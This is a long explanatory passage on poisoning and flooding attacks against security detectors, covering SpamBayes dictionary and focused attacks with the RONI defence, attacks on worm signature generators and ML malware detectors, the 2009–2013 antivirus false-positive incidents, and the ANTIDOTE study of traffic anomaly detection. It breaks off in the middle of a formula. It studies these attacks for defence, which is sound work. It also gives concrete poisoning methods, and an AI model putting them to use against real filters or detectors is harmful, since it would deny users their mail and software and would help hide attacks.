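Chaff is harder to design when a detector's rules are secret. Roesch (2001), in *Patch for stick*, complained that ISS could hide a crude fix inside its closed software, whereas attackers could study anything Snort did. But traffic built from one detector's rules can still trigger alerts in another. When Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer sent their 949 Snort-based imitations past Net Prowler, a closed commercial detector, it raised alerts for about 11% of them. Net Prowler also missed five of the seven real attacks they tried, so the low figure is probably due more to missing rules than to an ability to tell imitations from real attacks.

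Attackers can also recover secret rules. Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues traced RealSecure's program instruction by instruction to learn what it checked. They used what they learned to evade the detector and argued that the same method would help an attacker flood it.

A learned detector has no list of conditions to copy, so an attacker must study the model, build a substitute or send test inputs to find inputs that score highly, which may be difficult. In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) tested five learned detectors for the network that connects a car's electronic components. They assumed that the attacker knew the detector and could slightly change the data bytes in each message. The detectors largely resisted attempts to cause false alarms, but the changes made them miss many more attacks. The paper also cites earlier work by Aloraini and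 colleagues, who reliably caused false alarms in several such models.

An attacker flooding a detector doesn't have to keep changes to the traffic small. Stick's packets were made to look like attacks, and an attacker could also send a learned detector copies of known attacks that cannot harm the machines they reach. The owner could still put a connection check in front of the model, and throttling and grouping work on alerts from any source. But if the owner retrains the detector with the flood traffic labeled harmless, the flood also becomes a poisoning attack.

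## Poisoning the SpamBayes filter so that it blocks legitimate mail

SpamBayes learns from the mail its users receive, and spammers write much of that mail. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how an outsider could use this to make the filter block legitimate messages. The attacker only has to send emails, and the attack works even if the victim correctly labels them all as spam.

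Nelson and colleagues assume that an organisation retrains one filter on everyone's mail, perhaps once a week, and that the attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over its headers. They class any attack that creates false positives as an availability attack, a narrower definition than the Berkeley group's from 2006.

SpamBayes had more than 700,000 downloads, and other programs use the same learning algorithm. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019) lists the spam filter in the Thunderbird email program, the learning component of SpamAssassin, and BogoFilter. The attack's effect on each would depend on how the program uses the learned score. SpamAssassin combines the score with other checks.

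### From word counts to a decision

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives each word a raw score based on the training mail. If *p* is the share of spam emails that contain the word and *q* is the share of legitimate emails that contain it, then

raw score = *p* ÷ (*p* + *q*).

A word that occurs only in legitimate mail scores 0, and one that occurs only in spam scores 1.

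Raw scores are unreliable for rare words, since a single appearance in spam would be enough for a score of 1. SpamBayes therefore smooths the raw score by mixing it with a default value:

smoothed score *f* = (*k* × *x* + *n* × raw score) ÷ (*k* + *n*).

Here *n* is the number of training emails that contain the word, *x* is the score of a word the filter has never seen, and *k* sets how much weight *x* carries. With *x* = 0.5 and *k* = 1, a word seen in one spam email and nowhere else scores 0.75. After 100 such emails it scores 0.995.

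To score a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with Fisher's method, a statistical technique for pooling independent tests:

- *H* = 1 − *C*(−2 × the sum of ln *f* over the chosen words)
- *S* = 1 − *C*(−2 × the sum of ln(1 − *f*) over the same words)
- message score = (1 + *H* − *S*) ÷ 2

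*C* is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution, with two degrees of freedom for each word. *H* is close to 1 when the words look like spam, and *S* is close to 1 when they look legitimate. If the evidence is mixed, the message score is near the middle. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if it scores up to 0.15, "unsure" between 0.15 and 0.9, and spam above 0.9.

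### Why correctly labelled spam does damage

When a user labels an email, SpamBayes counts that label as evidence about every word in it, including any everyday words the spammer added.

Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails. The attacker sends 100 emails that all contain the same long list of words, and the victim labels them as spam. The table shows the effect on three words from the list, using *x* = 0.5 and *k* = 1 for the smoothing:

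| Word | Legitimate emails with the word | Spam emails with the word | Raw score | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 5 | 0, then 100 | 0, then 0.95 | 0.08, then 0.95 |
| Common | 500 | 10, then 110 | 0.02, then 0.18 | 0.02, then 0.18 |
| New | 0 | 0, then 100 | none, then 1 | 0.5, then 0.995 |

For the rare word, *q* stays at 5 ÷ 5,000, or 0.1%, while *p* rises from zero to 100 ÷ 5,100, or about 2%. This makes the word about 20 times as frequent in spam as in legitimate mail. The common word appears in 500 legitimate emails, so the attacker would need about 545 attack emails to push its raw score above 0.5.

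Just a few rare words can put a legitimate message at risk. If its only significant words are the rare word and the common word, the attack raises its score from 0.01 to 0.64, and the filter labels it "unsure". With three such rare words and one common word, the score rises from almost 0 to 0.93, and the message goes to the spam folder.

Searching the training data for wrong labels would not stop this attack, because the attack emails really are spam. Training only on the filter's mistakes may not stop it either. An email full of ordinary words may get past the filter, and the user then adds it to the training data by marking it as spam. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reported that the email security company Postini had already claimed that such corrections could cause false positives.

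### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues treat the choice of words as an optimisation problem. The attacker has some idea of how likely each word is to appear in the victim's next legitimate email, and chooses words to maximise that email's expected spam score. The problem is easy in SpamBayes because adding a word to an attack email does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An extra word can therefore only help the attacker. Someone who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every possible word, which in practice means sending a dictionary.

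The experiments used a public collection of 92,189 emails, built from the mail of the energy company Enron with added spam. Nelson and colleagues compared two word lists, an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. The lists shared about 61,000 words, but the Usenet list also included slang and common misspellings, and it did more damage. Adding 101 attack emails based on the Usenet list to a training set of 10,000 emails, or about 1%, made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

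The attack hardly changed how SpamBayes classified spam. The spammer benefits when users give up on the filter, or have to search the spam folder for legitimate mail so often that they read the advertisements anyway.

The 1% figure is a share of messages, and attack emails are far longer than normal ones. With 204 attack emails, about 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set, and the dictionary version contained seven times as many. Excluding extremely long emails from training would stop the attack in this form. Nelson and colleagues expected that attackers could adapt, but did not test this.

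Adapting would require more emails, however, because each word's score depends on how many spam emails contain it. An attacker who splits the list across ten shorter emails needs roughly ten times as many emails for a similar effect. The 101 messages would become about 1,000, which an administrator is more likely to notice. The attacker could reduce that number somewhat by leaving out words that the victim seldom receives, or words so common in legitimate mail that the attack can't shift their scores much.

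### The focused attack

An attacker who wants to block one particular message can use a much shorter list of words. In an example from Nelson and colleagues, a dishonest contractor sends a customer spam containing the names of rival companies and their products and employees, so that the filter will block competing bids. These names work well because few will have appeared in the customer's earlier mail, and in the table above, the new word ends up with the highest score of the three.

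Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails, using an inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. To simulate partial knowledge, they gave the attacker a fixed probability of guessing each word in the target email. When the attacker sent 300 emails and guessed 30% of the words, the filter reclassified 60% of the targets as "unsure" or spam. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. The paper describes 300 emails as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.

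The attack was weaker with fewer emails. When the attacker sent 100 emails and guessed half the words, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time. These percentages are rough because they are based on only 20 targets.

Partial guesses work because wrong guesses do little to weaken the attack. When Nelson and colleagues plotted the scores of the words in three target emails before and after the attack, the scores of the words the attacker had guessed usually rose a lot, while the others fell slightly. They fell because the attack emails added to the total amount of spam, so words missing from those emails appeared in a smaller share of it.

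Both attacks rely on the victim labelling the attack emails as spam. In the follow-up *Misleading learners*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2009) added a third attack that gets spam into the inbox.

### Rejecting harmful training messages

Nelson and colleagues proposed two defences. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) measures what each email would do to the filter before letting the filter learn from it:

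1. Draw 20 emails at random from the existing training mail, and another 50 for checking.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails, and a second on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many more of the 50 emails the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with five random samples and average the results.
5. Reject the candidate if it does too much harm.

The training sample is small so that a single email has a visible effect. In the experiment, every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly accepted legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average. None of the 120 ordinary spam emails reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these values rejected all the dictionary emails without rejecting any ordinary spam.

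The gap is convincing for the emails tested, which came from seven versions of the dictionary attack. An attacker who knew the cut-off could try emails with shorter word lists, each doing less harm, and the experiment does not show how many of these RONI would let through. RONI also needs several extra rounds of training for every candidate email, although each round uses only about 20 emails.

RONI failed to distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam. A focused attack aims to block a future message, and the 50 emails used for checking may contain nothing similar to that message. For example, the contractor's spam would look harmless in a test on last month's mail if no rival had yet written to the customer. The defender could add sample bids to the checking set, but would have to anticipate which kinds of messages an attacker might want to block.

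### Moving the thresholds

The other defence leaves the attack emails in the training set and adjusts the two thresholds. The idea is that the attack raises the scores of all mail, so legitimate messages may still score lower than spam even if they no longer score below 0.15. The defender trains a filter on half of the training mail and uses it to score the other half. For each possible threshold *t*, the defender then calculates

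*g*(*t*) = spam scoring below *t* ÷ (spam scoring below *t* + legitimate mail scoring above *t*).

The value *g* is the share of missed spam among all errors the threshold would cause, and it rises from 0 to 1 as the threshold rises. The defender sets the lower threshold where *g* is 0.05 and the upper one where it is 0.95. Nelson and colleagues also tried 0.10 and 0.90, which gives a narrower "unsure" range.

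Under the dictionary attack, the adjusted filter never sent legitimate mail to the spam folder, and it labelled only a moderate amount "unsure". But it also labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attack emails were only 1% of the inbox. Users therefore have to either read through nearly all the spam or ignore the "unsure" messages and lose some legitimate mail.

Moving the thresholds would have worked well if the attack had raised every score by the same amount. In the worked example, however, the rare legitimate word rises from 0 to 0.95, while a word that already scores 0.98 can rise by at most 0.02. The scores of legitimate messages therefore move closer to those of spam, and no pair of thresholds can separate messages whose scores overlap. Changing the thresholds still makes a trade-off along the ROC curve, but the attack has made the curve itself worse.

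### Allergy attacks and correlated outliers

Researchers had found similar weaknesses in network security two years earlier. Several experimental systems could compare suspicious traffic with normal traffic to write detection rules for worms, which are programs that spread by themselves between computers. In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) showed that an attacker could make such a system block the traffic of the network it was meant to protect. They named the attack after the immune system's reaction to harmless substances.

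One target was Autograph, which finds suspicious traffic by looking for computers that scan the network. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues explain in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* that if a computer contacts too many unused addresses, Autograph treats it as a scanner and collects whatever it later sends to real addresses. The attacker deliberately scans the network, then sends ordinary requests, such as those for a popular web page. Autograph finds the pattern these requests share and produces a rule that also blocks everyone else's requests for the page.

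A natural defence is to check each new rule against stored normal traffic and discard the rule if it matches too much of it. In 2007, Chung and Mok argued that this does not solve the problem when normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and they presented two attacks that get past the check. The defence resembles RONI and has a similar weakness, because the stored traffic cannot include what legitimate users will start sending later.

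The allergy attack works because Autograph wrongly labels harmless requests as part of a worm, so better labelling would stop it. The correlated outlier attack, described by Newsome, Karp and Song in *Paragraph* (2006), works with correct labels, as the attacks on SpamBayes do. It targets one of the learning methods in Polygraph, another system that writes rules for detecting worms. This method divides each byte pattern's frequency in suspicious traffic by its frequency in normal traffic. It then multiplies these ratios to score a connection, as if each pattern were independent evidence.

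Suppose that ten patterns always occur together in one type of legitimate request, which makes up 5% of normal traffic. The attacker puts a random three of the ten into each copy of the worm:

- Each pattern now occurs in 30% of worm samples and 5% of normal traffic, which gives a ratio of 6.
- A legitimate request with all ten patterns scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.
- A worm sample scores 6³, or 216, for its three patterns, multiplied by the ratio for the bytes the worm really needs. If those bytes occur in every worm sample and in one normal connection in 100,000, the total is about 22 million.

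The legitimate request now scores higher than the worm. A threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks 5% of normal traffic, while one high enough to spare that traffic misses every copy of the worm. More training samples do not help, because they have the same proportions. The result is an availability attack if the defender chooses the low threshold and an integrity attack if the defender chooses the high one.

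Newsome and colleagues suggested that the correlated outlier attack could also work on spam filters, for example with words from job offers, which few people would want to lose. Unlike Polygraph, however, SpamBayes also counts words that suggest a message is legitimate. Nelson and colleagues gave this as one reason why the analysis does not carry over directly. They also pointed out that Newsome and colleagues had not evaluated the attack against a real system.

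### Poisoning current malware detectors

Recent experiments have mostly used malware detectors, which often learn from other security products' labels. Developers collect files from services such as VirusTotal, which accepts files from anyone and scans each one with about 70 antivirus engines. They treat a file as malicious if enough engines flag it. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, poisoning could reliably make such detectors flag one chosen program, but small amounts of poison had much less effect on false alarms overall.

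In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) added a tiny file that antivirus engines recognise as malicious to harmless Android apps. They put it in a folder that the detectors they studied do not examine, and the apps behaved as before. VirusTotal flagged all 160 of the altered apps they submitted, with an average of 13 of its 62 engines flagging each one. It flagged none of the 20,284 apps they had repackaged without the file. A detector trained on these results would learn to classify apps with ordinary features as malicious.

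To avoid contaminating public data, the researchers simulated the poisoning itself. They trained three types of model on about 33,000 apps, with the threshold set so that each detected 95% of malware. The false-positive rates were as follows:

| Poisoned share of the training set | Linear model | Boosted decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
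| 5% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 13.9% |

Lan and colleagues describe the effect of 1% poisoning as denial of service, which seems too strong for these figures. The figures are not directly comparable with the 36% for SpamBayes, whose thresholds stayed fixed, but the attack is clearly weaker. One likely reason is that a dictionary email changes the score of almost every word, while a poisoned app mainly affects apps that resemble it. A small increase can still matter at scale. If an app store scanned 100,000 harmless apps with the linear model, 1% poisoning would raise false alarms from 1,700 to 2,200, and reviewing them would take about 30% more time.

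*Trust Under Siege* also includes a targeted attack on TikTok's Android app. The researchers added five slightly altered versions of the app, labelled as malware, to the training data, where they made up 0.015% of the samples. With thresholds that allowed a 1% false-positive rate, four of the five detectors flagged the unaltered app in all ten runs, and the fifth did so in eight. Detection of malware hardly changed. Lan and colleagues call this an integrity attack, as NIST would, although the Berkeley group would call it a targeted availability attack.

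A stricter threshold protected TikTok in some cases. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the linear model never flagged it, even with 1,000 poisoned versions in the training data. But the model caught only about 57% of malware at that rate, compared with 92% at the looser threshold. The researchers also tried removing training examples whose labels differ from those of the most similar examples. This often failed because the poisoned versions resemble one another and share the same false label.

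The hidden file works only as long as detectors ignore the folder that contains it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, removed this limitation in an attack on Windows malware detectors. They copied short byte sequences that trigger antivirus engines into harmless programs, which changed the engines' decisions but left the programs almost the same to a learned detector. On VirusTotal, 30 programs that no engine had previously flagged were then flagged by an average of 26 engines each.

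In the main experiment, 13 antivirus engines supplied the labels for eight detectors of different designs. When the training data contained 100 poisoned copies of each of 30 harmless programs, the detectors flagged an average of 87.5% of the original programs, or 97.5% when Microsoft Defender alone supplied the labels. With five copies of each, they flagged 58% and 75% respectively. The detectors' overall performance score on other files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points on average, so a routine test would probably not reveal the attack.

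Yang and colleagues tested six existing defences against poisoning. In the experiment with 13 engines, which also included malware that the attacker wanted the detectors to miss, the defences lowered the attack's average success rate from 92% to between 82% and 87%. They suggest limiting how many near-identical files a training set can include, which could weaken an attack that relies on 100 copies of one program, but they did not test this. They also assumed that the poisoned files reach the training set, although developers who check where files come from, or scan them again later, may remove some first.

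Poisoning does not always need false labels, even for these detectors. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, altered harmless Windows programs to look malicious and added them to the training data with the correct label, "harmless". When a tenth of the training data was poisoned, the detector caught 83.9% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the poison was altered malware instead, it caught 86.1%. The difference is small, and because the experiment measured lost detection at a fixed false-positive rate, it gives little indication of how many false alarms users would see. Other researchers also use "availability" for lost detection. *BRFID* (2026), for example, applies it to poisoning that makes an intrusion detector miss more attacks.

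A detector that keeps retraining may be harder to clean up after an attack. Some detectors store old examples and reuse them in every update, so one corrupted example can influence all later versions, as *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out. Others label new files with their own predictions and then learn from those labels. *ADAPT* (2025), which describes one such malware detector, warns that poisoning could make it reinforce its own mistakes and produce persistent false positives or false negatives. The paper leaves defences to future work.

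## Doctored files and false alarms in antivirus products, 2010–2013

Antivirus companies produce many of the labels that malware detectors learn from, and they use one another's verdicts. Between 2009 and 2013, unknown attackers exploited this sharing to make antivirus products flag legitimate software. The best-documented case occurred in March 2013, when Microsoft's product flagged a printer installer and two other harmless programs, affecting hundreds of thousands of customers.

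### How verdicts spread between companies

Around 2010, antivirus laboratories received tens of thousands of samples a day, far more than their analysts could examine. As Reuters later reported, companies swapped samples, licensed one another's detection engines and sent suspicious files to services such as VirusTotal. If an engine appeared to have missed a malicious file, VirusTotal sent a copy to the engine's maker. *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts*, a 2010 blog post by the Slovak antivirus company ESET, argues that VirusTotal probably expected the recipient to check the file before adding a detection.

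Public product tests gave companies a reason to skip that check. Testers who used hundreds of thousands of files could not verify them all, so they often counted a file as malware if several products flagged it. A product could then lose points for correctly letting a harmless file through. In a 2010 post, *On the way to better testing*, the Russian company Kaspersky Lab blamed such tests for the growing habit of copying verdicts.

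Agreement between products is good evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose that each of four products wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. All four will flag about one harmless file in 100 million if their errors are independent, but one in 100 if three of them copy the fourth.

Batchelder and Jia (2013), in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, describe how Microsoft's automated system turned a sample into a detection:

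1. It collected files from customers and other companies.
2. It ran and inspected each file, checked it against patterns written by staff, and recorded other companies' verdicts.
3. It combined these results with the file's reputation and classified the file.
4. If the file seemed malicious, it generated a signature, a pattern for recognising the file and sometimes its relatives.
5. It released the signature to customers and monitored their computers' reports for false alarms.

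In the second step, the system copied other companies' verdicts as labels. Signatures recognised related files by their similarity. Batchelder and Jia name no learning algorithm, so the system learned only in the broad sense that new samples changed what it detected without anyone writing a rule, but that was enough to make poisoning possible. Microsoft later added trained models, and *Protecting the Protector Hardening Machine Learning Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Parikh, 2018) cites the 2013 attacks as background to the company's work on protecting those models.

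### The experiments of 2009 and 2010

A German computer magazine created one clean file and asked Kaspersky Lab to add a false detection for it. The magazine then uploaded the file to VirusTotal, and some months later more than 20 scanners flagged it. The results appeared at a security conference in October 2009.

Kaspersky Lab repeated the test with more files and presented it to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. It created 20 clean files, added fake detections for 10 of them and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal several times. After ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged the 10 files.

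Later accounts give different numbers of files. Reuters counts the 10 with fake detections, while a company statement, Kaspersky (2015), counts the 20 the company uploaded. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), a security news site, attributes the 10 files to the German magazine, apparently merging the two tests.

Reuters also wrote that the 14 companies had "blindly followed Kaspersky's lead", but ESET, which had flagged none of the files, pointed out that several of the 14 flagged only one or two. At least one product labelled the files merely "suspicious", and only in its online scanner. Kaspersky Lab thought that some detections came from aggressive heuristics, which are general rules for spotting unusual programs. Results for the 10 files without fake detections could have helped to separate those detections from copied ones, but the company's post doesn't give them.

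An accident a few weeks later provides stronger evidence of copying. In March 2010, the Spanish company Panda Security published a harmless program that let customers test their connection to its online scanner. Panda's own product flagged the program on purpose. On 20 March, Kaspersky's product began identifying it as a variant of Bredolab, a real malicious program, with the suffix "djl". Six days later, Fortinet's engine used the same name and suffix. The dated list in Panda Security's *Automated false positives* shows that 14 engines besides Kaspersky's called the program Bredolab by mid-May.

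Two companies that independently mistake a file for malware are unlikely to give it the same wrong family name and the same arbitrary suffix. The 14 engines represent fewer than 14 separate decisions, since McAfee alone supplied two of them. Kaspersky Lab had removed its signature by 3 June, but that did not automatically remove the other companies' signatures.

### From altered copies to the originals

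In November 2012, Kaspersky's products flagged the Steam gaming client, Mail.ru's game centre and Tencent's QQ client. *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* (Kaspersky, 2015), by the company's chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, gives the fullest account. For several months, the company had received several dozen slightly altered copies of these programs through VirusTotal and similar channels. Someone had inserted malicious code into them, apparently in exactly the places that automatic systems searched. Kaspersky's system classified the copies as malicious and stored them in its malware database.

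Flagging the altered copies was arguably correct, since they contained malicious code. But when the legitimate publishers released updates, Kaspersky's system compared the new versions with its database, found them very similar to the altered copies and flagged them too. The company then changed its detection algorithms, but altered files kept arriving in 2013.

The attack on Microsoft began on 6 March 2013. Someone inserted fragments of antivirus signatures into harmless programs, in the section that normally holds resources such as icons and text. The attacker submitted the files to VirusTotal through Tor, which hides a user's address. Microsoft's system misclassified them as disguised malware and generated signatures for them. Some of these signatures used code from the original program instead of the inserted fragment, so they also matched the unmodified program.

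The next day, Microsoft's product flagged an installer for a Brother printer, an Epson service and a small utility. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that Microsoft released fixes within eight hours. Batchelder told Reuters that it took about six hours to work out why the printer software had triggered an alarm. A partner company also had a false alarm because of a copied signature.

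Microsoft found about 300 altered clean files from 6 March to 12 April. A second series, which began on 29 April, contained about 2,000 junk files that nobody had seen on real computers. These files exploited a different weakness, a type of signature that relied on a CRC. A CRC is a short checksum meant to catch accidental errors in data, and an attacker can construct two files with the same one. One junk file produced the same signature as VisualBoyAdvance, a harmless program for playing old video games. Batchelder and Jia describe the result as "almost" a false positive.

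Reuters reported that Microsoft eventually found thousands of "good files that had been altered to look bad". The counts in the slides suggest that most were junk files and that hundreds were altered copies of useful programs.

Batchelder and Jia thought the attacker was still learning which samples Microsoft accepted, whose verdicts it trusted and which signatures were weak. This would make the early submissions a confidentiality attack in preparation for an availability attack. They imagined that the attacker would next alter real malware so that its signature also matched a chosen victim's program. They searched three months of records for signs that someone had already tested this. They found six suspicious events, but nothing conclusive.

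Other companies had similar experiences. Yuval Ben-Itzhak, AVG's former chief technology officer, told Reuters that the company had received waves of bad samples for about four years, usually four times a year. The last wave came in early 2013, and they stopped after AVG added special filters and improved its detection engine. Avast found many altered network drivers, with copies for different language versions.

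Nobody has established the total damage, partly because antivirus products also raise false alarms when no attacker is involved. In AV-Comparatives' independent *False Alarm Test August 2010* (2010), the number of false alarms on clean files ranged from 2 for F-Secure to 46 for Kaspersky. A company with dozens of ordinary false alarms could easily overlook a few that an attacker caused.

### The accusations against Kaspersky Lab

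On 14 August 2015, Reuters published allegations by two anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab that the company had secretly caused false positives in rivals' products for more than ten years, mostly between 2009 and 2013. They said that researchers spent weeks or months studying competitors' software, and that the company then inserted bad code into a common program and sent the result anonymously to VirusTotal. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets and said that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish companies he believed were copying his products.

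Kaspersky Lab denied the allegations and said it had been a victim itself. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters said it had no evidence linking the company to the printer case. Batchelder declined to comment on whether Kaspersky Lab was involved. He had earlier told his staff not to look for the culprit, because he wanted to fix the industry's reliance on trust instead.

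Two weeks later, Reuters reported on emails from 2009 that it attributed to Eugene Kaspersky. In one, the writer described a growing desire to "smack them with their falses", meaning AVG. In another, the writer called a similar operation against a Chinese competitor in 2002–2003 a success. Kaspersky (2015) replied that the emails "may not be legitimate" and repeated its denial. If genuine, the emails would be evidence that the company's chief executive had considered such attacks and believed that one had worked. But as Reuters acknowledged, they do not confirm that anyone attacked AVG, and they were written about three years before the false alarms of November 2012.

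Boris Sharov, chief executive of Dr.Web, a Russian rival of Kaspersky Lab, told KrebsOnSecurity that his company had run its own test more than three years earlier. It sent two slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them at first, and about half of the products did a week later. Unlike Kaspersky Lab in its 2010 experiment, Dr.Web never marked the files as malicious.

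Sharov doubted that Kaspersky Lab had deliberately attacked its rivals, and argued that a company which analyses every file itself "will never be fooled like this". The second claim is too strong, because Microsoft and Kaspersky Lab both ran their own analyses and their systems still generalised from an altered file to a clean one.

The technical evidence does not identify the attacker. Whoever made the files knew a lot about how antivirus engines worked, so it could have been a competitor or a skilled malware writer. Avast's chief operating officer, Ondrej Vlcek, suspected that well-equipped malware writers were making trouble for the industry for fun. At a private meeting in Berlin in October 2013, companies considered whether the attacker was a rival vendor or someone powerful who was adjusting malware to avoid detection. They reached no conclusion, and the attacker remains unknown.

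### Stopping a false verdict from spreading

In 2010, ESET proposed that each company validate samples itself. Kaspersky Lab and ESET then published a joint post, *Cascading false positives*, which pointed out that VirusTotal's operator had never endorsed the service as a substitute for this validation. Another company's verdict can still help an analyst decide what to examine first, but it becomes dangerous when an automatic system counts it as independent proof.

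After the 2013 attacks, Microsoft stopped giving automatic "credit" for detections and required companies that shared samples to attest where they had obtained them. The attestation requirement addressed the spread of altered files through sample sharing, which validation by one company could not stop. In August 2013, two of the altered files turned up in a test set used by AV-Test, a testing laboratory. Companies had passed them to sample distribution services, which passed them on to the testers. A product that correctly ignored the files could therefore have scored worse, which would again have encouraged copying.

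Lists of known good files offer a second check. A company can store a cryptographic hash of each clean file, a short value computed from the file's contents that changes if the contents do. The product then skips files whose hashes are on the list. Before releasing a signature, the company can also test it against its whole collection of clean files and reject it if it matches any of them. This test matters more against altered copies of clean files. An altered copy has a new hash, so it won't be on the list, but a signature made from the copy's harmless part would still match the original in the collection.

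The check fails for programs that the company has never seen. Sharov said that Dr.Web could never gather every clean file in the world, and the 2012 false alarms appeared when publishers released new versions. A digital certificate, which lets a product verify who published a file, can help with updates. But attackers can try to manipulate a certificate's reputation, and Parikh describes synthetic traffic designed to build a good reputation quickly.

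Microsoft's precautions against false positives already included large lists of clean files, checks on new signatures and live monitoring. After the March incident, it also made its signatures narrower. When the system recognised an altered clean file, it could use only a static signature, and static signatures now had to match the file's SHA-1 hash as well. Such a signature will not normally flag the original program, but it also misses any new version of a malicious file, so companies cannot rely on it for malware that changes constantly.

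Staged release limits the damage from errors that pass all these checks. Suppose a bad signature would affect 300,000 computers if every customer received it at once. If the company first sends it to a random 1% of customers, and monitoring detects the error before the next stage, it will affect only about 3,000. But when the signature is correct, the other 99% of customers wait longer for protection. This delay matters because malware is short-lived, which Batchelder and Jia give as one reason for automating the process.

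Fast reversal works best if the product has quarantined the flagged file instead of deleting it, because a quarantined file can be restored. Even then, users may lose access to a program or device for several hours. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) warns that a single false positive can require considerable engineering and support work, and sometimes leads to data loss or an unavailable system. Companies that have copied the verdict also need to withdraw it, so the company that issued it has to tell them about the error.

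### Similar attacks since 2020

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists a later incident, *VirusTotal Poisoning*, which it dates to 2020. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks files and demands payment. Someone had used a tool called metame to rewrite the code of one sample and submitted many variants within a short time. The variants' code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same compilation time. Some could not run, but products still classified them as the same ransomware.

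An early version of the entry, *added VirusTotal case-study*, states that the variants poisoned models' training data and that most of them would not run. Neither version reports how much any model's decisions changed. The incident resembles Microsoft's junk files more than the printer case, because the attacker started with malware and nobody needed the broken variants. The variants could still waste analysts' time, make the ransomware seem more common than it was and teach a model to recognise traces of metame. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown.

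The closest recent parallels are laboratory attacks. Yang and colleagues, whose poisoning results appear in the previous section, automated the search for fragments that trigger antivirus engines. Their program overwrites part of a malicious file and scans it again. If the engine no longer flags the file, the overwritten part contained something essential to detection, and the program keeps narrowing the search until it finds a single byte. This took about 19 scans per byte, close to the number needed to search a file of up to one megabyte by repeated halving.

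The program then copies a short sequence around that byte into harmless files. It found usable sequences for 10 of 13 engines, all except those from ESET, Avira and F-Prot. Microsoft Defender flagged almost all the altered files, while Kaspersky's engine flagged 54%. A harmless file containing part of a signature could therefore still trigger false alarms in many engines in 2026, as in 2013.

Kozák and Jureček instead targeted learned detectors. They modified seven programs that disguise malware so that each one altered a harmless file until the detector flagged it. The modified versions were about as successful at this as the originals were at disguising malware. At deployment time, however, such an attack affects only the altered copy, not people who use the original file. To harm them, the attacker also needs a way to extend the false detection to the original file, such as a badly chosen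 signature, a similarity match or retraining.

Yang and colleagues recommend extra checks, such as running the file in an isolated environment, for files whose labels change abruptly or on which few engines agree. This could show that a program with an inserted fragment is harmless, because the fragment would do nothing when the program ran. It would be less useful for the files that Kaspersky Lab received in 2012 if their inserted code really was malicious. The company would then need to recognise that most of each file came from a legitimate program and base its signature only on the rest.

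## Poisoning a network traffic detector so that it misses attacks

The poisoned emails and altered program files described so far made detectors flag harmless things. Poisoning can also serve an integrity attack, in which the attacker corrupts a detector so that it later misses something harmful. The Berkeley group studied this with a detector that looks for unusual surges of traffic on an internet backbone, the high-capacity network that connects a provider's main sites. The attacker's goal was to hide a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with traffic. In *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), the attacker first sent chaff, or junk traffic, along the planned route. This raised the share of floods that the detector missed from under 4% to 28%, while increasing average traffic on the affected links by only 10%.

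### How the detector learns normal traffic

The experiments used traffic from Abilene, a US research network with 12 nodes and 15 links. The network had 144 flows, where a flow is the traffic from one node to another. An operator can easily measure the total traffic on each link, but not the separate flows that share it. The detector therefore received 54 measurements every five minutes, covering the traffic in each direction on the 15 links and the traffic entering and leaving each node.

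These numbers do not vary independently. Traffic on most links rises during the day and falls at night, for example, so a few common patterns account for most of the variation. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these patterns:

1. It subtracts each link's average, so that only the variation remains.
2. It treats each set of 54 numbers as a point in a 54-dimensional space and finds the direction in which the points vary most. This is the first principal component.
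3. It finds the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. On Abilene, four directions captured most of the variation.

The detector splits each new measurement into a part that these directions can reproduce and a remainder, called the residual. If *x* is the measurement, *c* the averages and *V* a matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, the detector flags a time slot when

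‖(*x* − *c*) − *VV*ᵀ(*x* − *c*)‖² > *Q*,

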